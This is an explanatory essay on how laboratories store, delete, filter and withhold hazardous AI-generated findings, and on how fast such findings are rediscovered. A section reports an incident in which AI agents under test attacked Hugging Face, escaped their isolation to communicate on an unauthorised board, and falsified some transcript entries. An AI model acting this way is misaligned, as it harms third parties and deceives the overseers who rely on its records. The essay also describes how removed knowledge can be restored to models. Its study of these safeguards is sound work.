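Customers usually have to trust a cloud provider's word that a file has been deleted from its backups. A court can also block deletion. In May 2025 an American court ordered OpenAI to keep chat logs it would normally have deleted, because newspapers suing the company wanted them as evidence.

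### The message board of July 2026

An incident in July 2026 gives some idea of how much agents can leave behind. Some agents that OpenAI was testing on computer security tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Three investigators from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, examined the records.

According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate. In less than a week, they left more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that nobody had authorised. The board was in a store meant for software packages, which held about 20 million files and directories by the time OpenAI copied it. The investigators also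 received about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' work, often many millions of tokens long. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

Even if the transcripts averaged only one million tokens, they would contain nearly a billion words. A person who read 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need more than 30 years to finish them.

METR's investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises, so they gave most of the reading to AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable". One agent missed a large amount of data, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The agents also wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which the investigators found hard to check. METR was studying agent behaviour and did not try to count items that could help someone cause harm, so its figures show only how much material can accumulate.

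The board was also a shared memory that no person had set up. Researchers told METR that the models involved had been improvising such boards since at least May. A laboratory could delete every log it knew about and still miss a store its agents had created.

### Why a fact is hard to find in the weights

A person can locate a hazardous finding in an agent log and delete it. Removal is harder once a laboratory has trained a model on the log, because the model's weights do not store the finding in a single place.

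During training, software runs the model on an example, measures the model's error, and shifts the weights slightly to reduce it. The next example shifts the same weights again. After billions of examples, each fact depends on many weights that also reflect other facts.

A model with only two weights shows the difficulty. Suppose it multiplies its first input by *a* and its second by *b*, then adds the results, and that it has learned two facts:

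- inputs of 1 and 1 should give 4
- inputs of 1 and −1 should give 2

The only weights that fit both facts are *a* = 3 and *b* = 1, and neither weight alone stores the first fact. Setting *a* to zero would change the answers to 1 and −1, so both facts would be lost. Changing the first answer to 0 while keeping the second at 2 requires changing both weights, to *a* = 1 and *b* = −1.

An attempt to remove one fact from a large model may damage other facts or leave much of the target fact in place, because the model has billions of weights and nobody has a full list of what else they encode.

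### Leaving data out of training

It is safer never to train a model on hazardous facts. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on all the available text and others on text filtered to remove material related to biological threats. The stricter filter removed about 8 percent of the documents in the main phase of training. The models trained on filtered text did much worse than the others on questions about dual-use biology, but about as well on unrelated subjects.

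The team then trained the models further on the kind of text it had removed. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as models in which the team had suppressed the knowledge after initial training. Other methods of suppression had usually failed within several hundred steps.

This is a large improvement, but *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that someone with a suitable dataset could reverse the filtering with less than $100 of computing.

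Data filtering may work better in larger models. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for hazardous knowledge and removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. The effect grew with model size, and in the largest models filtering slowed learning about medicine as much as dividing the computing power by 7,000 would.

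However, a filtered model can still use a fact it is shown. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did well on questions when given a passage containing the answer. An agent running on a filtered model could therefore read a hazardous result in an old log and build on it, so filtering the model does little good if agents can still read the logs.

### Removing knowledge afterwards

Filtering may come too late for an unexpected result, because the laboratory may have trained a model on the data before anyone recognised the danger. The laboratory can then try to suppress the knowledge in the trained model. Circuit breaking, one of the better methods, trains the model so that harmful subjects disrupt its internal processing. O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking did about as well as filtering at first. It was better at stopping a model from using a dangerous passage given to it,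 and the two methods worked well together.

But circuit breaking wore off quickly, even when the team trained the model further on harmless text from Wikipedia. An automated laboratory might update its model every week with new results, so knowledge that its staff thought they had removed could come back without anyone trying to restore it. O'Brien and colleagues quote an earlier explanation for this kind of failure, that further training usually adds a thin "wrapper" over abilities that remain underneath. People can often restore removed knowledge, and no defence in the study withstood a combination of methods for doing so.

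*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) describes an attempt to avoid the problem by separating sensitive subjects from the start of training. The network has a small added module for each of these subjects. Training on virology text, for example, always updates the virology module but only sometimes updates the shared weights. The developer can then switch the module off for most users and leave it on for vetted ones.

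In a test with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language, removing knowledge by switching off a module withstood further training about as well as filtering the training data did, and much better than removing knowledge after training. The test was fairly gentle, with about half a million tokens of further training compared with 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*, and Roland and colleagues expect more training to recover some of the knowledge. Their method also removed knowledge far better than filtering when only part of the sensitive data had labels. That would help a laboratory with badly labelled records, but somebody still has to choose the sensitive subjects before training, which is hard to do for unexpected discoveries.

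A cruder remedy is to restore a copy of the weights from before the hazardous training and delete every later copy. The model loses anything else it has learned since, and the laboratory has to know which data went into each version. Jimenez and colleagues want people to monitor where training data comes from and how AI outputs return to it, partly because false results could spread from one model to the next. Records from this monitoring would also help a laboratory trace a result that is true but dangerous.

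### Biological models trained without viral data

Maiwald and colleagues trained versions of the protein model ESM-2, ranging from 8 million to 3 billion weights, with and without viral proteins in the training data. Leaving out the viral proteins made the models worse at predictions about viruses but had little effect on their other predictions.

The gap between the filtered and unfiltered models on viral proteins grew with model size. In a test of predicting the effects of mutations, going from the smallest model to the largest improved the filtered version's predictions about viral proteins only 36 percent as much as the unfiltered version's. For other proteins, the filtered version improved 99 percent as much.

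Further training on the missing data restored almost all of the lost performance and cost less than $80 even for the largest model. The cost rose with model size, so it might become an obstacle for much larger models. Maiwald and colleagues trained only one copy of each version and tested only one family of models. They also measured performance on ordinary predictions, which is weak evidence of whether someone could use a model to cause harm.

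These results make the earlier experiment with the DNA model Evo 2 easier to interpret. Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, had no unfiltered version of Evo 2 for comparison, so they could not tell how much filtering had reduced its performance. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes the recovery in that experiment as partial and concludes that filtering slows or deters misuse but does not block it.

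Some biological models may contain more information about viruses than their training data would suggest. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) tested Evo 2 and, according to Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, showed that harmful knowledge may persist in the model's hidden layers, the stages of calculation between input and output. *ViroBench* (2026) found that another DNA model classified viruses well although its training data included no viral sequences. It may have learned from the remnants of old viruses in other organisms' genomes. Classifying a virus is far from designing one, but the result suggests that a filter can miss related information in data that look harmless.

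Maiwald and colleagues saw less of this in their protein models, which mostly needed data on a viral family to do well on it. The viral data in their study were public, so anyone could train a model on them again. But if the pattern holds more widely, locking or deleting a hazardous finding that exists only in a laboratory's own files should make it much harder to put the finding back into a model.

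Maiwald and colleagues considered their main conclusion a possible information hazard but published it because it showed the need for other safeguards. They withheld the weights, the filtered and removed data, and the code for the further training. The paper describes the work in enough detail for another group to repeat it, so withholding these materials mainly prevents a misuser from getting them ready-made.

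### Why auditors need the logs

Deleting a hazardous file prevents anyone from stealing it. But after an accident, investigators need to know what the system found, when it found it and who could have known. In the enzyme case, the log was the evidence that the company could have read the toxicity result on 12 March. A company could delete such a log to conceal evidence and claim it did so for security.

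The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks outside investigators should establish which models and safeguards were involved and how the agents' reasoning developed, then try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs. A full investigation could take weeks or months.

The July investigation would have been impossible if OpenAI had automatically deleted logs after two weeks, because the period it covered ended on 13 July and the investigators first arrived on 29 July. A 30-day limit would have allowed the first two visits but not the third, in mid-August, when the investigators received their fullest set of transcripts. OpenAI could have suspended deletion once it knew about the attack. But a laboratory has no reason to do that for a hazard it hasn't noticed, such as the enzyme result, which lay unread for two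 months.

Keeping everything doesn't guarantee a complete or accurate record. Most of the transcripts were missing a small part of the agent's activity. METR estimates that agents deliberately falsified entries in more than 7 percent of them, though all the cases it found were small tests and easy to spot.

### Split keys, hashes and sealed review

A laboratory can keep a record without letting any one person read it. It encrypts the record and divides the key among several people, using a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. Suppose the key is 7. The laboratory picks a secret slope, say 3, which gives the line

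*y* = 7 + 3*x*.

It gives its biosafety officer the point (1, 10), its university the point (2, 13) and a government agency the point (3, 16). Any two of them can draw the line and find that it crosses *x* = 0 at 7. One alone learns nothing, because a line through a single point could cross anywhere. Real systems use very large numbers and a special form of arithmetic, but work the same way.

Split keys also solve much of the problem with backups. If the laboratory encrypts every record before it leaves the building, and two of the three people later destroy their points, all the backups become unreadable at once, wherever they are. The method fails if somebody has kept the assembled key or an unencrypted copy. It also suits finished work better than a running project, whose agents need to read the data.

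Encryption can also preserve weights as evidence. OpenAI told METR that it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted it from research access", apparently referring to the internal research model behind most of the agents in the July attack.

Another compromise is to delete records quickly but keep a hash of each one, as Anthropic does for unpublished software flaws. If each hash also covers the hash before it, nobody can change an old entry without changing all the later hashes. An auditor could then trust any surviving copy but could not learn from a hash what a deleted record contained, so the technician's doctors would still not know what had made her ill.

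Short entries can be guessed from their hashes. If a toxicity score is a whole number from 0 to 100, a thief could compute all 101 possible hashes and see which one matches. The laboratory can prevent this by adding a long random number to each entry before hashing it and deleting that number along with the entry. It should also compute the hashes on equipment that the agent can't control, since a hash can't show whether an entry was falsified before it was hashed.

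Under sealed review, auditors read complete records on the laboratory's premises and publish only what is safe. In the July investigation, which worked roughly this way, the investigators read raw transcripts at OpenAI and gave the company a private report with more than 100 excerpts of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 of them in the public version and could remove other confidential details. METR says these cuts left out nothing important to its conclusions, except where its report notes otherwise.

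The investigators could do this only because OpenAI invited them. METR acknowledges that, in some drafting decisions, it considered whether companies would invite outsiders again. Reviewers of hazardous biology would be more independent if they had a legal right to see the records. Their notes would need as much protection as a screener's list of flagged findings.

Split keys and sealed review work well together for records that someone has flagged. An unnoticed hazard will be in the ordinary logs, so a laboratory working with pathogens should encrypt those too and keep them for at least several months. Deletion makes most sense for hazardous designs that a panel has examined and that are not needed for an investigation.

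### Measuring what a laboratory has stored

Laboratories could make these choices more sensibly if they knew how much hazardous material they had. One way to estimate it is to search the same records with two different methods and compare the results, much as biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake. Suppose the first search finds 40 hazardous records, the second finds 30, and 20 are in both lists. The second search found half of the records that the first one found, so it probably found about half of all the hazards. The estimated total is

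40 × 30 / 20 = 60.

The two searches found 50 different records between them, so about ten remain undiscovered. As with two-stage filters, this works only if the searches make different mistakes. If they tended to find the same records and had 28 in common, the same calculation would give a total of about 43, with apparently only one record missed.

A second measurement would show how far records spread and whether deletion works. Staff could add 100 harmless entries to an agent's logs, each about an invented compound with a unique name. A month later, they would search for the names in shared memory, other projects' files and backups. They would then delete all the entries they knew about and search again after 30, 90 and 180 days.

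They could also query any model trained in the meantime about the compounds, and compare its answers with its answers about invented compounds that were never in the logs. If 20 of the 100 entries were still readable after 90 days, the laboratory would know that it couldn't yet promise to delete a real hazard.

### Whether any rule covers logs or weights

The U.S. Government policy of July 2026 doesn't mention agent logs or model weights. The closest provisions are its rules on risk mitigation plans, which list strict cybersecurity and limits on transferring technology among the possible safeguards. But a project that everyone thought safe needs no such plan, so its files could stay unprotected. Under the policy, institutional committees must also keep all the records they need to show compliance, which favours retention.

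Some rules protect weights for other reasons. A California law in force since January 2026 requires the largest AI developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued an export rule for the weights of the most heavily trained closed models, but announced in May that it would not enforce it. Both rules cover only the largest developers or training runs, so a small protein model that a laboratory trained on its own hazardous results would probably fall outside them.

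The US Atomic Energy Act restricts information about nuclear weapon design based on its content. The restriction applies from the moment the information exists, whoever produces it, so in principle it covers a log file as fully as a paper. Courts have hardly tested this, and biology appears to have no equivalent. A similar law for biology would be risky because its boundary would be much vaguer, and a scientist could break it if a program left running overnight produced restricted information.

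Funding agencies could start more modestly by asking every automated project to list where it will store its results (including the agents' memory and any models it trains), who can read each store, and when it will be deleted.

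## How much time withholding a finding buys

Withholding a finding works at most until another group discovers it independently, which can happen however well the first laboratory secures its logs and model weights. A panel that withholds a hazardous result therefore needs a rough estimate of how long this rediscovery will take. Vaccine developers could make substantial progress in ten years, while a delay of ten weeks would mainly help people who can protect themselves with a software update.

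Nobody has measured this delay for automated laboratories. There are two simple ways to model it, and they give very different answers.

### Rivals who search separately

In the first model, several groups work in the same area, and each has a small, constant chance of making the discovery in any given month. Adding up their chances gives a total rate *r*, the number of rediscoveries to expect per year. The chance that the secret survives for *t* years is

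*e*^(−*rt*),

and the average delay is 1/*r*. Radioactive atoms decay according to the same formula.

If *r* is 0.06 a year, the average delay is about 17 years, but a few very long-lived secrets raise that average. Half of such secrets would last less than 12 years, and about one in six would last less than three.

The rate depends on how hard rivals are looking. If, for illustration, automated systems let them search the same area thirty times as much, *r* rises to 1.8 and the average delay falls to about 7 months. But rivals would probably spend much of their extra effort on other subjects, and a second search of the same ground adds less than the first.

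### Findings that need only a better model

In the second model, luck hardly matters. An AI system needs a certain level of capability to make the discovery, and any system above that level can make it fairly easily. The delay is then the time until rivals have such a system, plus the time until someone asks it the right question.

Other leading AI companies might reach the same finding within weeks or months. Everyone else has to wait for an equally capable open-weight model, meaning one whose weights anyone can download. *Open-weight models*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, reports that as of 29 May, the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026 on Epoch AI's general index of capability. It also reports a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly.

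In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones at computer attacks. It reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well on short tasks as closed models released four months earlier. On long simulated attacks, it matched a model released almost seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, rates GLM-5.2's general abilities as equal to those of a closed model from December 2025, a lag of about six months.

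These figures are a rough guide at best. AISI warns that its results apply only to computer attacks, and that open-weight models may not repeat the large jumps that closed models made in April 2026. Developers can also tune a model to do well on public tests, so some of the figures may understate the real lag.

The lag also starts when the first model is released, not when the discovery is made. If a laboratory finds something dangerous with a model that has been on sale for three months, a four-month lag leaves only one month. A company using an unreleased model, as OpenAI did for its 722 mathematical manuscripts, would have longer.

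Once a capable open-weight model is available, searching with it may cost very little. Running one of AISI's long simulated attacks cost about $85 with a leading closed model and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the cheaper model did not get as far. Safeguards barely interfered with AISI's tests of the open models.

### Why similar systems make the same discoveries

The first model adds up the rivals' chances, which is correct only if their searches are independent. Two groups that use the same AI system, or two systems trained on mostly the same text by similar methods, are likely to try the same ideas and miss the same things.

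Suppose two groups each have a 6 percent chance of making a certain discovery this year. If they search independently, the second group's chance is still 6 percent after the first succeeds. But if both depend on the same AI model and ask it nearly the same question, the first group's success shows that the model can produce the answer, and the second group will probably find it too.

Similarity between groups can also delay a discovery. If thirty independent groups each have a 6 percent chance of making it within a year, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.94^30, or about 84 percent. If the groups were perfect copies of one another, the probability would be only 6 percent, but when one succeeded, all thirty would. A discovery beyond every current system could therefore stay hidden longer than the calculation for independent groups predicts, and then become available to everybody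 at about the same time. A laboratory whose own system has already made the discovery cannot count on this delay, because similar systems could make it too.

In April 2026 Jeremy Stanley, who works on open-source projects, wrote that he was tempted to assume others could trivially find any flaw that a researcher had found with a language model, so there was no point in keeping it secret (reproduced in Walton (2026), *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*). Jacob Bachmeyer agreed, because a model will give similar results to anyone who asks it a similar question (quoted in Obenour (2026), *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*). Stanley also worried that AI companies train on their users' prompts, so the first finder's work could make the flaw easier for the next user to find.

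Real searches are not perfect copies of each other, because users ask different questions, give their systems different tools and data, and get somewhat different answers even to the same question. Reality is probably a mixture of the two models, closer to the second when the discovery needs little besides a good AI system.

### What defenders could finish in time

Whether a delay is long enough depends on the defence. The table gives the chance that each defence is ready before anyone rediscovers the hazard. The last column assumes that rivals get a model capable of the discovery after four months and that one of them then takes a month, on average, to make it. The times needed for each defence are rough estimates.

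| Defence | Time needed | Separate rivals, *r* = 0.06 | Separate rivals, *r* = 1.8 | Better model in four months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software patch | 30 days | Over 99% | 86% | Nearly 100% |
| Update to DNA screening software | 90 days | 99% | 64% | Nearly 100% |
| Vaccine at the speed of the first Covid-19 vaccines | 1 year | 94% | 17% | Under 0.1% |
| Vaccine at a more usual speed | 10 years | 55% | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |

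The last two columns have similar average delays, seven months and five, but different implications for defenders. With separate rivals, the risk starts on the first day, so every week of work on a defence matters. If secrecy depends on having a better model, defenders are fairly safe for four months and have very little time after that.

Rediscovery doesn't necessarily lead to harm, because the second finder may be another careful laboratory that also withholds the finding. But each rediscovery increases the number of people who could publish it.

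### The unilateralist's curse

In 2016 Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described what happens when any one of several people can act alone in a way that affects everyone. In one of their examples, a group of scientists accidentally creates an airborne form of HIV. Most think publishing would be too dangerous, but one disagrees and mentions the result at a conference.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse. It can happen even when no one is reckless or selfish, because each person's estimate of whether publication would do more good than harm contains some error. The finding becomes public even if only the most optimistic person thinks it should, so the decision depends on whoever has made the largest error in that direction. Winners of auctions tend to overpay for a similar reason.

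If *n* people hold a secret and each independently has a probability *p* of publishing it, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If 20 holders of a finding each have an independent 5 percent chance of publishing it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 percent. With five holders it is 23 percent, and with 50 it is 92 percent. A company that keeps its finding secret may therefore gain little if others keep rediscovering it.

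Bostrom and his co-authors recommend a principle of conformity, under which people in this position give weight to each other's views, for example by discussing the question, taking a vote or deferring to an agreed authority. Even a weak version, requiring any two of the 20 to favour publication, would lower the chance of publication from 64 to 26 percent. Requiring three would lower it to about 8 percent.

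Independent finders may not know about one another. A company that discovers a hazard can't ask rivals whether they have found it too without hinting at what it is. A trusted organisation that received confidential reports from all of them could recognise when several had found the same hazard, much as coordination centres already do for software flaws. It shouldn't give every holder a veto over publication, though, because the most cautious holder's errors would then decide whether the finding was published. James Diggans suspected this had happened among reviewers of the redesigned proteins.

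### Rediscovery of software flaws before AI

The best data on rediscovery comes from software, because people record who reported each flaw and when. Two studies in 2017 tried to estimate the rate, partly to inform a debate about whether governments should keep flaws secret for spying.

Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND obtained data on more than 200 exploits (programs that use a flaw to attack a computer) from a private group that had kept the underlying flaws secret. They estimated that outsiders would find and disclose about 5.7 percent of the flaws in such a collection in a year, which is close to the rate of 0.06 in the first model. They also estimated that an exploit and its flaw lasted 6.9 years on average before public disclosure, which corresponds to a rate nearer 0.14. This one dataset therefore supports a fairly wide range of rates.

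Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris studied more than 4,300 software flaws, mainly in web browsers and Android. They concluded that someone else also found between 15 and 20 percent of them within a year. In the first model, this implies a rate of 0.16 to 0.22 a year and an average delay of about four and a half to six years before rediscovery.

The two groups measured somewhat different things. RAND's private collection probably contained flaws that were hard to find, while Herr and his colleagues studied popular programs that many people were searching for flaws at the same time. Neither method counts people who find a flaw and tell nobody, as most attackers do, so the true rates were probably higher.

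The Android figures also cast some doubt on a constant rate of rediscovery. About 14 percent of those flaws had a second finder within 60 days and 20 percent within 90 days, but only slightly more than 21 percent did within 120 days. A constant rate would have given about 26 percent at 120 days. Perhaps second finders had already found all the easy flaws by the third month. But people also stop searching for a flaw once developers patch it, so patches may explain some of the slowdown.

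### Eleven reporters and a broken embargo

The evidence from 2026 is more dramatic but less systematic. In April the security researcher Himanshu Anand reported a flaw that let people buy goods from an online shop without paying. The company told him he was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks, according to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*. Someone who sorts such reports for a living also said that once anyone had found a flaw with AI, near-identical reports arrived within days.

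Ten further reports in six weeks is a rate of about 87 a year, well over a thousand times RAND's figure. The case shows how fast rediscovery can be for an easy flaw, but it can't give an average, because Anand wrote about this flaw for its striking number of reports and nobody writes about flaws with only one finder. As Anand pointed out, the count also leaves out everyone who found the flaw and didn't report it.

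The evidence for rediscovery is weaker in a second case from that spring, though it is often cited as an example. Hyunwoo Kim found a way, now known as Dirty Frag, to take complete control of most Linux computers. On 7 May he gave the details to a private list of Linux distributors under a five-day embargo. An outsider published one of the flaws behind Dirty Frag the same day. No distribution had a patch ready, and The Decoder reports that Microsoft confirmed attacks within 24 hours.

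The Decoder says that third parties had independently discovered the same class of flaw, but LWN, a Linux news site, wrote at the time that nobody knew whether it was a parallel discovery. Kim had already sent proposed fixes to the mailing list for Linux networking developers, according to Help Net Security's *Dirty Frag*, so the outsider could have worked backwards from those. The embargo failed either way, but if the fixes revealed the flaw, this was a leak and provides no evidence about *r*.

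### The PHP flaws of October

The flaws announced on 21 October in PHP, a programming language behind a large share of the world's websites, are a much clearer case of rediscovery. Two groups found them independently. Sundararajan identifies the groups as Calif, which used OpenAI's models, and Google's security company Wiz, which used in-house models. She adds that people had suggested as early as 2004 that such an attack might be possible but had never made it work.

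This pattern fits the second model better than the first. If the flaws had been found once every 22 years on average, the chance of a second discovery within six months of the first would have been about 2 percent. A second discovery that soon is more likely if AI systems had recently become good enough to find the flaws, especially as the groups apparently used different systems. A single case can't settle the question, though, because people discovered tens of thousands of flaws in 2026, and a few unlikely coincidences would have happened anyway.

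The flaws stayed secret after a second group found them, because both groups reported them privately. The PHP developers gave 18 hours' notice of a patch so that people could prepare to install it. According to the Hindustan Times, somebody then accidentally released a video of the attack, and a security company published its fix six hours early. Others could use the video and the fix to work out the details.

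It is less clear how much harm the leak did. Sundararajan reports that Cloudflare, which protects websites from attacks, counted attempts rising from thousands to millions. But in Reuters' *AI-discovered bugs may soon trigger fresh disruptions, cyber experts say*, the head of research at another firm, Hunt.io, said a day after the announcement that the criminals he tracked appeared to have failed to build a working tool. Cloudflare's chief executive had heard of some successful attacks, though only anecdotally. Daniel Stenberg, who leads development of the file-transfer program curl, told Reuters that AI tends to find exotic flaws that are hard to exploit. If so, keeping many of them secret for even a short time could be enough.

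### The move to 30-day deadlines

In November, two organisations that report large numbers of software flaws decided that their findings no longer stayed secret for long. Under its *90+30 policy*, Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gave developers 90 days to fix a flaw. If they met the deadline, the team waited 30 days after the patch before publishing details, so a flaw fixed on day 83 stayed private until day 113.

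On 13 November Google's Project Zero dropped the extra month. It will now publish every flaw 90 days after reporting it, whether or not a fix exists. The period will fall to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028, according to Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026). Natalie Silvanovich of Project Zero wrote that a flaw reported today is "a much higher immediate risk to users than one reported last year." This is partly because several parties, some of them malicious, are now more likely to find the same flaw during the embargo, and partly because attackers can work out a flaw almost immediately from its patch.

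Anthropic followed on 16 November. Its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* cuts the target from 90 days to 30 for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 for others, starting with reports made on 1 January 2027. If a patch comes out sooner, Anthropic may announce the flaw then. It can also give a developer who is making progress 14 more days.

According to ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, the company said the old policies assumed that people fixed flaws at human speed and that independent rediscovery was unlikely, but "neither assumption holds today." Anthropic said it was seeing a higher rate of rediscovery as models improved, but the quoted statement doesn't give a figure, so the rate can't yet be compared with the 2017 estimates. Anthropic's statement is still useful evidence, because Anthropic and Google together see thousands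 of reports and had little to gain from annoying the developers who receive them.

Anthropic's policy sets a shorter deadline for serious flaws, but Project Zero's does not. Project Zero argues that a flaw's severity affects how much harm it does but not how likely attackers are to find it. This is mostly right. A more serious flaw does more harm whether it is published too early or an attacker discovers it secretly. Anthropic's shorter deadline makes sense if it persuades developers to fix serious flaws first, or if attackers search hardest where the rewards are greatest.

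Project Zero and Anthropic also disagree about the value of keeping technical details secret once a patch exists. Project Zero now sees none. Anthropic will usually wait 30 days before publishing full details, down from 45, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*. Anand's experience supports Project Zero's view, since he used a language model to turn a published patch into a working attack in half an hour. Criminals apparently did not exploit the PHP flaws in the first day, which gives some support to Anthropic's view.

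A shorter deadline helps only if developers can meet it. Vendors warned Project Zero that an immediate change would expose unfixed flaws to attackers and that some vendors might stop trying, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028*. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins predicted that volunteers would eventually "just burn out and give up." Silvanovich replied that volunteers had fixed every flaw her team reported to them in 2026 within 30 days, except one that took 31. But Anthropic has a large backlog of unpatched flaws and is giving developers an extra 30 days on serious ones that have already passed the old deadline. Project Zero sends fewer reports and chooses flaws with demonstrated effects, so its experience may not apply to everyone.

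Attackers can act quickly once details are public. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) describes a flaw in remote-access software that an AI agent discovered. One group of attackers was using it within four days of its disclosure, and five more within a week. Users who had not updated by then gained nothing from the earlier secrecy.

### Secrets that lasted

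Older cases suggest that secrecy can last much longer, though usually not as long as people remember. In 1940 American physicists set up a committee to hold back journal papers on nuclear fission, after Leo Szilard had spent more than a year urging colleagues to stop publishing. In May of that year, Louis Turner of Princeton wrote a paper suggesting that common uranium could be turned into a new element, now called plutonium, suitable for releasing nuclear energy. The paper came out in 1946.

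The paper stayed private for six years, but others reached similar conclusions within six months. The German physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker did so in July 1940, and physicists in Britain did at around the same time. Germany lacked a working reactor, though, and secrecy may have contributed to that. Enrico Fermi had measured how well pure graphite would work in a reactor, and Szilard persuaded him not to publish. German physicists made their own measurement, got a discouraging result, and relied on heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much the secrecy mattered, since the cost of pure graphite may have deterred the Germans anyway.

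Withholding findings can alert rivals to the research. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped printing papers on fission, concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. A company that regularly published its system's results and then stopped in one narrow field could tip off rivals in the same way.

Public-key cryptography, which lets two people exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a secret key, has a similar history. Most secure websites depend on it. James Ellis of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, worked out around 1970 that it was possible, and his colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973. GCHQ kept both findings secret until 1997, but the ideas stayed out of public view for only about four to six years. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea in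 1976, and three researchers at MIT found essentially Cocks's method in 1977.

IBM offers a better example of useful secrecy, because it used the delay to build a defence. In 1974 its staff knew of a powerful way to attack ciphers, now called differential cryptanalysis. They kept the method secret and designed the Data Encryption Standard to resist it, and banks around the world went on to use the standard. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published the method about 16 years later and found that the standard held up well against it.

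All three cases come from a time when only a few people could do the research, which kept *r* low. The government could also enforce wartime secrecy with criminal penalties. An AI company holding back a biological result today would probably face more rivals and have fewer ways to stop them.

### Why biology may be different

Rediscovering a biological result can require months in a laboratory, whereas rediscovering a software flaw may take only a computer. If a better AI system suggests a dangerous change to a virus, a rival still needs the virus, suitable equipment and skilled staff to test it. The delay is then the time until rivals have a comparable model plus the time the experiments take. The Ginkgo project took six months, so a rival that waited four months for a comparable model and then did a similar amount of work would need about ten months.

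Withholding designs that exist only on a computer buys little time, because a rival could produce a similar list soon after getting access to the right software. Neither group would know for certain which designs worked. An automated laboratory that withholds its test results keeps back the part that takes rivals longest to reproduce.

Fewer groups study dangerous pathogens than search for software flaws, which also lowers the rate of independent rediscovery. But biology groups can reach similar results at nearly the same time when funders want the same question answered, as Fouchier's and Kawaoka's groups did with H5N1. Withholding only one of their papers would have gained very little time. The rate for a particular hazard therefore depends on whether others are already working on it, which a panel can partly learn from grants, conference talks and preprints.

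A rumour could also shorten the delay greatly. A rival who hears that a certain kind of experiment succeeded, as anyone at Fouchier's conference talk did, can concentrate on it and ignore the many that would have failed. A laboratory that wants the full delay must withhold its success as well as its method, which makes it harder to explain why others should start work on a defence.

The slower pace of biology also works against defenders, as Shevlane and Dafoe's comparison with software suggests. Four months of secrecy can be long enough to patch software, but a new vaccine usually takes years. Even the first Covid-19 vaccines, which drew on earlier research into related viruses, took about 11 months from the publication of the virus's genome to their first authorisation. If rediscovery took ten months, it would come about a month too soon for a vaccine developed at that speed.

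A ten-month delay could still be valuable if somebody used it to prepare. DNA suppliers could update their screening software, health agencies could arrange tests for the new strain, and vaccine developers could at least start work. If the laboratory tells nobody, the danger arrives ten months later and the public is no safer. General defences such as disease surveillance might improve a little in that time, but so would the tools available to attackers.

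The panel should therefore decide whom to tell, and estimate what those people can finish, before it decides how long to hold a result. If nobody could do anything useful before rivals were likely to reach the same result, holding it achieves only a delay. That delay may still be worthwhile when publishing would give attackers a method they could use at once.

### Measuring rediscovery in biology

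Biology has no equivalent of the 2017 studies, but researchers could start with existing records. Scientists who solve a protein's structure normally deposit it in the Protein Data Bank before publishing, and the bank records the date. The economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein have used these dates to study what happens to scientists when rivals publish first. The same records could show how often two groups solve the same structure independently, how much time separates them, and whether that gap has shortened since scientists began using AI to predict structures.

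Protein structures are popular targets, so they would probably overstate the rate of rediscovery for obscure results. In a better test, automated laboratories would give several hundred harmless, unpublished results to an independent archive, which would record the dates and keep the results sealed for a few years. Half the results should come from computation alone and half from physical experiments. The archive would look for matches in new papers and among other laboratories' sealed results. Comparing the sealed results would catch some of the rediscoveries that nobody publishes.

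If the archive followed 100 of the experimental results for a year and six were rediscovered, the true yearly rediscovery rate would probably be between 2 and 13 percent, which includes RAND's estimate for software but not the higher estimate from Herr and his colleagues. If 60 were rediscovered, the rate would probably be between 50 and 70 percent, and few findings would stay secret long enough for a vaccine to be developed.

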